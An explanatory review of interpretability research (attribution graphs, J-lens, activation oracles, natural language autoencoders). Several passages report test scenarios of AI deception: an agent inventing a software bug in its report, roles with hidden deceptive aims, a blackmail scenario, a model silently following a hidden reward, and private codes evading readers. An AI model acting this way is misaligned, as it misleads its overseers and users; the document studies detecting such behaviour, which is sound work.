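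Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. The graph suggests that when the model wrote its final answer, 491, it drew on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the early result. This agreed with what the researchers had seen when they translated the model's activations into sentences.

This evidence is less direct than the Dallas swap, because the graph estimates each feature's effect from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model then reports 492. The graph also explains only the number, not why Opus left out the disagreement, which is probably what a user would most want to know.

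The case shows that the method can be useful for a model working with tools, but the task involved only one sum and one tool call. A graph explains a single output token, while a model that reasons at length or works as an agent may write thousands of tokens, each depending on earlier ones. In 2025, Anthropic said that understanding such long chains would require better methods and perhaps AI help in interpreting the results. ADAG, a 2026 system from Transluce, provides some of that help by automating much of the tracing and describing the resulting graphs in words.

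### Is it the model's circuit or the copy's?

One objection to the Dallas graph is that, even if every arrow is correct, it explains a substitute for Haiku, and only on one prompt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises the first part of this objection. It argues that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate, which makes it hard to connect their features to the layers' weights or to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of text.

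Ameisen and colleagues concede much of this. A transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data perfectly and still compute them differently from the model. The exact match between the repaired copy and the original isn't evidence that they compute in the same way either, because the error nodes guarantee that match.

They also give an example of what the copy might hide. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which each write to only one layer, show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version combines these repeated steps into single early features. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model has this loop, the graph misrepresents it.

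Researchers test the graphs on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked the effects perfectly. When they made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

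Some of the successful tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers hold the altered activity in place up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer has to match the graph. They also tend to change whole groups of features at once and to use the layer where the effect is largest. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output because these choices can't guarantee them.

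Those changes are sometimes very specific. In the addition problem 36+59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to itself would have made the last digit 2.

The second half of the objection, that a graph covers only one prompt, is harder to answer. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so a circuit found on one prompt may involve different features on the next, even when the model is doing the same thing. They also tried to map the connections between features across all prompts. Most of the map was hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The map became much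 clearer when they limited it to features used in adding two-digit numbers.

Features found on a prompt about Oakland had the expected effect when swapped into a prompt about Dallas, so they generalize somewhat. The interventions are therefore good evidence that Haiku has an intermediate step for the state and uses it, but much weaker evidence that every arrow in the graph is correct or that a new question would produce the same graph.

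### Using the model's own neurons

One way to avoid the problem of a substitute is not to train one. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce, traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They first used sentences that require a singular or plural verb, such as "The parents", which needs "are". To score a circuit, they set all neurons outside it to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

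share kept = (score with only the circuit − score with everything averaged) ÷ (score of the full model − score with everything averaged)

About 200 neurons were enough to bring this close to 1. Averaging out only those neurons removed almost all of the preference.

Earlier attempts had needed far larger circuits, partly because they used what a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. That estimate treats the non-linear parts as fixed, much as Anthropic's does, but the final tests use the unmodified model.

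The researchers repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. Their method returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like the ones in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, steering just one "say a capital" neuron could usually change the top answer from the capital to the state.

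Finding the same steps in a different model with different units is the best evidence so far that they aren't an artefact of transcoders. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers knew Anthropic's result when they chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they picked a steering strength for each group.

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons can replace transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were much easier to interpret than neurons and produced simpler graphs. Arora and colleagues respond that Ameisen's group kept the neurons with the highest activations, when they should have traced which neurons affected the output. Arora's group agrees that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too big for a person to read easily.

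### Taking the weights apart

Features and neurons both describe a model's activity. Parameter decomposition is instead an attempt to split the weights that produce this activity into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given token.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of parameter decomposition, which divided the whole network into components that add up to the original weights. It then selected the few components that contributed most on each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) called that version impractical because it needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings. They replaced the large components with much smaller ones and trained a second network to predict which were needed for each input.

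In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere extended the approach to a complete, if tiny, language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term performs one of the simplest operations a matrix can. It measures how much of the direction v is in its input and outputs that amount in the direction u. The remainder Δ is whatever the terms don't capture, and training keeps it small.

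For every token, the second network gives each term an importance between 0 and 1. A term with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. This has to hold for any combination of unimportant terms. Otherwise, two terms that cancel each other out could both count as unimportant because removing them together changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the output. There are too many combinations to check them all, so training uses random ones and ones chosen adversarially to change the output as much as possible.

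The method found about 10,000 terms in use across the model, and an average token needed 205 of them. Allowing more terms did not increase the number it used. In the same test, by contrast, transcoders split their features into ever narrower ones as their dictionaries grew, which is probably why Ameisen and colleagues could not find a general feature for "during".

Parameter decomposition also works on attention, which is held fixed in Anthropic's graphs. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and in many models one head attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, Bushnaq and colleagues traced that behaviour to two terms that act across several heads. Ablating one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other terms in the same matrix had little effect. Analysing each head separately would have missed part of this mechanism.

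The parts do not yet reproduce the model well. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An adversary given 20 steps to search for a harmful combination did moderate damage, but with 160 steps it ruined the model's predictions. The researchers argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every such attack, though they don't consider theirs robust. Their decomposition used fewer parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective.

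The method's main advantage is that the parts are pieces of the model's actual weights, so a researcher who understands a part can edit it directly. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand part of how their model predicts words about emotion. Llama 3.1 8B is more than 100 times larger than that model, and nobody knows yet whether the method will work at that scale.

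## Reading the words a model is ready to say

Features, neurons and pieces of weight matrices all need someone to label them. Lens methods skip this step by using the tokens already in the model's vocabulary as labels. They turn an activation from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, takes the residual stream partway through the network and applies the model's final readout immediately, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

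logit lens: scores = W_U · norm(h)

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it to a standard size, and W_U is the matrix that normally scores every token after the last layer.

The logit lens works reasonably well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an activation near the end already resembles the final one. Earlier in the network, the direction for a concept can differ from the one W_U maps to the matching word, and the list becomes gibberish. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a question whose answer was "red", the colour of Mars, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones.

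That example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues that Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which first converts the activation into the form that the final readout takes as input. To find the conversion, the researchers calculate how much the final residual stream would change if they changed the activation slightly. The result is a Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the effect of one number in the activation on one number in the final residual stream. If both have 4,096 numbers, the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

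For each layer ℓ, the researchers average many of these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

They used a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the usual readout:

J-lens: scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged.

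A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with effects specific to how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging Jacobians over many prompts preserves the general readiness and shrinks the prompt-specific effects. Suppose that nudging an activation towards "spider" raises the score of the word "spider" by about 0.3 in a typical prompt. In only one prompt, a question about how many legs the animal has, the same nudge also raises the score of "8" by 0.9. Over a thousand prompts, the average effect on "spider" stays near 0.3, while the average effect on "8" falls to 0.0009.

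The average includes later positions because models often retrieve facts before using them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the model already retrieves basketball at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The review notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

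The tuned lens also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. It tends to show the answer rather than the steps leading to it. On the Mars question, it listed "red" first from about 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" lower on the list. The J-lens predicts the next token worse than the other two lenses through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they want to see the steps before the answer.

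The difference also shows up in small open models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, describes a test of the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on a Gemma model with 34 layers. "Spiders" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, before body parts such as "legs" replaced it. The logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

### A small part of the activation

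The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, namely that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. Researchers can use these directions much as they use SAE features, by writing an activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ, with no c below zero

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so with no limit on k, a sum of word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 directions. In the middle layers, beyond roughly that number, adding another word direction improves the reconstruction no more than adding a random direction would. They define the J-space as the set of all activations that such a short sum can produce. The part of a real activation that the sum captures is its J-space component.

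This component is small. In the layers the researchers measured, it explained at most 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what random directions explained. The SAE features they examined outside the J-space were mostly for grammar and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. *J-Space* points out that the figure doesn't mean the J-space fills 10% of the model's dimensions, and that variance doesn't measure how much information something carries.

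### Does it work like a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that this small component plays a role like that of the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialized systems that work separately and unconsciously, and people become aware of information when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to these systems. Information in the workspace should therefore be available for speech, deliberate thought and many different tasks, while routine processing should be able to continue without the workspace.

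In most of the tests, the researchers measure how much of each of two word directions an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In one test they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

The J-lens looks for directions that affect which words a model produces, so some connection with speech is expected. To test whether the rest of the activation could affect speech as strongly, the researchers built a representation of each concept without the J-lens, using the activation the model produced when they asked it to talk about that concept. They then split this representation into its J-space component, which accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space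 component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5%. They found a similar gap when they injected concepts and asked the model what it had detected.

Models also have some control over what is in the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared at the top of the list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence stayed the same. However, this is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems, because merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept barely reduced this effect, while telling it that the concept was irrelevant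 reduced it more.

The experiments on silent reasoning are more convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

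Swaps of the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, "8". If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The researchers also repeated the split between the J-space component and the remainder, using averaged activations from prompts that implied the same hidden step. The J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

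The outside review found this evidence persuasive and replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. But on some prompts in that model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the two may be less cleanly separated in other models.

A workspace should also let many processes use the same information. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a single swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. In the full test of 16 kinds of question, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions the J-lens doesn't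 find.

### What survives without it

If the J-space is a workspace, routine tasks should not need it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the language was French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during all these tasks, so seeing a word there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

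Some information stays out of the J-space until the model is asked for it. A model must track how many characters a line contains to continue text with lines of a fixed width. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping the counts did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the counts changed the answer from 46 to 65.

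They also suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers, except for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage, but translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

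These results support a real division of labour between the J-space and the rest of the model, but the researchers can't tell in advance which tasks need the J-space. They call a task automatic partly because the model can still do it without the J-space.

### How far the analogy with the brain holds

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, discussed drafts with the Anthropic team and suggested further tests. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a testable, mechanistic version of the theory. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. They see the closest parallels in its limited capacity, its broad connections to the rest of the network and its role in flexible tasks.

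One of their doubts concerned ignition. In the human brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response or quickly fades. The Anthropic team looked for something similar by giving Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one token was a numerical blend of two countries. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but still do not consider ignition fully demonstrated.

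Capacity is harder to compare. Many of the twenty-five active words are near-synonyms or describe the same thing, so the model may not be holding far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer.

Other differences are clearer. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once per token and can loop only by writing text and reading it back. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of a continuous self.

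Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. But they argue that, if consciousness is a matter of function, Claude has many of the ingredients that would suffice for some degree of it.

### Training on what the model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even if nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

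The researchers had Haiku 4.5 start on each of ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply them to the task in its own words. They removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on its answers, so the training never directly rewarded or corrected its actions on the tasks.

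The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and Haiku had to continue from there by writing a progress report. In the other, the instructions gave Haiku a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. A second model scored the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (clearly deceptive).

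After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the J-space while the model read these prompts. The researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model and repeated the tests:

| Test | Original | Trained | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
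| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words undid nearly all of the improvement and left the original model unchanged, which is good evidence that the implanted concepts caused the improvement. The second result is less clear, because removing the words made both models more deceptive and the trained one kept 0.25 of its original 0.33 lead. Most of that lead must therefore depend on something other than the removed words. Both tests concern honesty in one small commercial model, and nobody yet knows how widely the method works.

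### What the lens misses

Because the J-lens has one direction per token, it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, blackmail appeared as the fragment "black". The output is also an unordered list. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess how the model relates them, and some lists make no sense to anyone.

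The conversion is only an approximation because the real layers are not linear. J_ℓ also describes the average effect of a very small change, while a swap or ablation can be large. According to the outside review, false alarms are to be expected as well as missed concepts, and errors probably matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read. The review recommends using the J-lens mainly to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour. An empty list is weak evidence that nothing harmful is happening, since a harmful habit that had become automatic could bypass the J-space as line-breaking does.

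A small replication attempt raises the question of which models the method suits. *J-Lens*, a forum post, tested it on GPT-2, a small and much older model, and found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Refitting it on 150 text sequences barely changed this. The J-lens is not meant to predict the output, so that result alone is not very surprising, but it also did worse on a task where the post says it should do better in theory. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the J-lens beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5 even when fitted on only ten prompts, which suggests that lack of data is not the whole explanation. They don't know how the J-space depends on model size.

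In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens fails to detect what is there. *R-Lens* offers evidence for the second explanation. It changes how the Jacobian is calculated, for instance by treating the model's scaling factors as fixed, so that fewer errors build up going backward through the layers. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens listed "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first listed it at layer 14. Removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions in nearly all the models tested. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

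The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in *Circuits Updates* in October, deals with a different source of noise. It groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens changes and filters out spurious words. It still has one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it like the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds hidden reasoning steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

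Neither version solves the single-token problem, so Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens covering about 12,700 common words. They had Claude write passages that stop just before a given word, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and corrected for what all words have in common. Using this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first fragments of the two names had not worked. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of an intermediate step, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

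The oracle lens removes the restriction to single words by training one model to propose short phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction. Together, the phrases have to rebuild as much of the activation as possible. On a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug far better than a list of single words could. This method takes much more computation than multiplying by a matrix, and on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance, measured after rescaling the activations.

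## Translating internal activity into sentences

A sentence can express how concepts relate, which a list of words can't, so researchers have trained language models to take in an activation and describe it in ordinary English. These descriptions are easy to read and can express almost anything, but they can be false.

### Asking questions about an activation

The simplest methods need no special training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. Both insert an activation into a model while it processes a new prompt, and the model then describes the activation.

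Training works much better, but it requires correct answers. LatentQA, developed by Pan and colleagues, gets them from instructions. If a user asks a chatbot to build its next reply around a paradox in quantum mechanics, the researchers know what the chatbot is about to discuss. They can then record its activations and train a second model to answer questions about them.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of training data. An activation oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. A researcher puts activations into its prompt, asks a question, and gets an answer in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* lists three sources of training data for oracles: questions about hidden instructions, yes/no questions, and guessing the text just before or after an activation. One yes/no question, according to Anthropic,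 is whether a text expresses positive sentiment. The guessing task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had put into a model, such as facts about a person or a harmful tendency, when the input text contained no trace of it. The oracles could do this even though they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

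Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, found activation oracles frustrating because they gave answers too vague to be proved wrong and confidently made things up when pushed for specifics. In one set of 77 tests, about half the answers were vague or generic. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, then improved the training in four ways, such as feeding in activations from more layers. The changes made oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

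Part of the problem is that an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question without using the activation, for example when a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings of questions changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Researchers also have to think of the right question, and they can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know.

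### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The activation verbalizer writes a short text about an activation, and the activation reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone. If the estimate is close, the text must have carried much of the activation's information. The method requires no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

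The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. In the verbalizer's prompt, the researchers replace the list of numbers for one special token with the activation they want to explain. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a learned conversion turns its state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

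An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads documents cut off at random points and describes what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude sees only the documents, so its summaries are guesses about the activations.

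The two models then train together to reduce a single loss:

loss = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from AV(h)

Here h is the activation scaled to length 1, AV is the verbalizer, and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error can't be passed back through its discrete word choices. For the open models, the verbalizer generates several texts about the same activation, and each text's reconstruction error serves as its score.

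Suppose activations had only two numbers and h were (1, 0). If the reconstructor turned one text into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (0.6, 0.8), their squared errors would be 0.4 and 0.8. Training would favour the first text, regardless of its content.

To keep the text readable, the researchers also penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. Some early runs without a warm start ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising. With the full method, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 and the text remained readable, although the writing steadily got worse.

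The texts also became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on information they knew was in the context, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose for all three models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing the explanation should let researchers change the model's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

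The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer the model:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The second line scales the difference to a fraction α of the activation's length and adds it to the activation. The researchers did this only at the line-break token. With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes.

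The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", but for that model they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus.

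Another weakness of the experiment is that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without affecting a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's text did.

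The researchers then edited the text to say that even numbers were penalized, and steered with the difference at the token where the formula ended. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did, and the model still always answered with a number. The edit contained no instruction to say an odd number, so this is better evidence that the NLA had found something the model used to choose. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

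Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited activity affected the choice but question whether it was a belief about the situation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering would change the output in the same way.

### Nothing in the training requires truth

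Because the loss compares only lists of numbers, a false text gets full credit if it leads the reconstructor to the right activation.

NLA outputs often contain false claims, which researchers call confabulation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the NLA's claims against the passages. About 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about finer details. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage.

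Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the explanations and put little weight on any single detail. They recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then testing those by other means. In one case, NLA explanations suggested a hypothesis about why a model was answering English prompts in Russian, and the researchers later found faulty training data that supported it.

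On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, as expected if false claims don't match the activation. But the results were too noisy to use the reconstructor to judge individual claims. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

These figures cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. There are no similar figures for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the main reason to want an NLA. The researchers found that the NLA's texts generally agreed with active SAE features, but the texts often made more specific claims than the features could support.

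The warm start strongly affects how plausible an NLA's claims are. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers started one NLA from deliberately false summaries written by Claude and another from honest summaries. After training, the two reached almost the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. But a judge model found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The second NLA's figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

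One possible reason is that Claude usually quoted the last few words of the document correctly, even when told to make everything else up. Those words may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The experiment used a small model and a small training set, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate, but the result shows that a high FVE doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true.

### Looking for hidden codes

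The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code. The choice of a synonym or the order of paragraphs might carry information that a human reader would never notice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code that depended on exact wording or order by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Such a code should not survive these changes, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing the texts to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but compression also removes ordinary information. The researchers expect enough training to eventually produce a code, though they haven't seen one.

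A paraphrase test would miss a code made of false but meaningful claims. If the verbalizer regularly wrote "a king" for a certain kind of court official, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and the code would survive translation into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* compares the usual reconstructor's score with that of an independent one, which should expose codes that work only for the original pair.

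### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem would remain even if every code were ruled out. They imagine an explanation in two parts. It begins by listing words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second, which is about what the state does, could be deleted without affecting the score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, which need not depend on whether the claim is true.

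They make the same point about the Dallas example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how Texas helps the model get from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score both descriptions equally. The experiment that replaced Texas with California does test Texas's role as the middle step.

Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they did not run experiments on claims about a state's role. But they are right about the score. The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from steering and other outside checks, and the FVE adds little. They also point out that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for what safety researchers most want to find, such as a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion of being tested, where nobody can look up the right answer.

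Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer is a black box. Its descriptions could present its own inferences from an activation as the model's. They could also omit things, since a model may not be able to put everything it represents into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

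### Reading the activation or guessing the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby words. A verbalizer could recover those words and then write what a clever reader would say about them. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion and studied it in oracles, which are trained mostly to predict nearby text. A related worry is that an oracle, being a capable language model, can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

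To separate the two, Jakkli and colleagues needed cases where the words were the same but the model's state was different. They gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found neutral phrases that could appear in the reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". If the oracle could detect that something was missing, its answers should have differed between the two versions, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases.

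However, when the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing visibly changed. So the oracle could detect information that wasn't in the text, at least when the researchers had added it to the activations.

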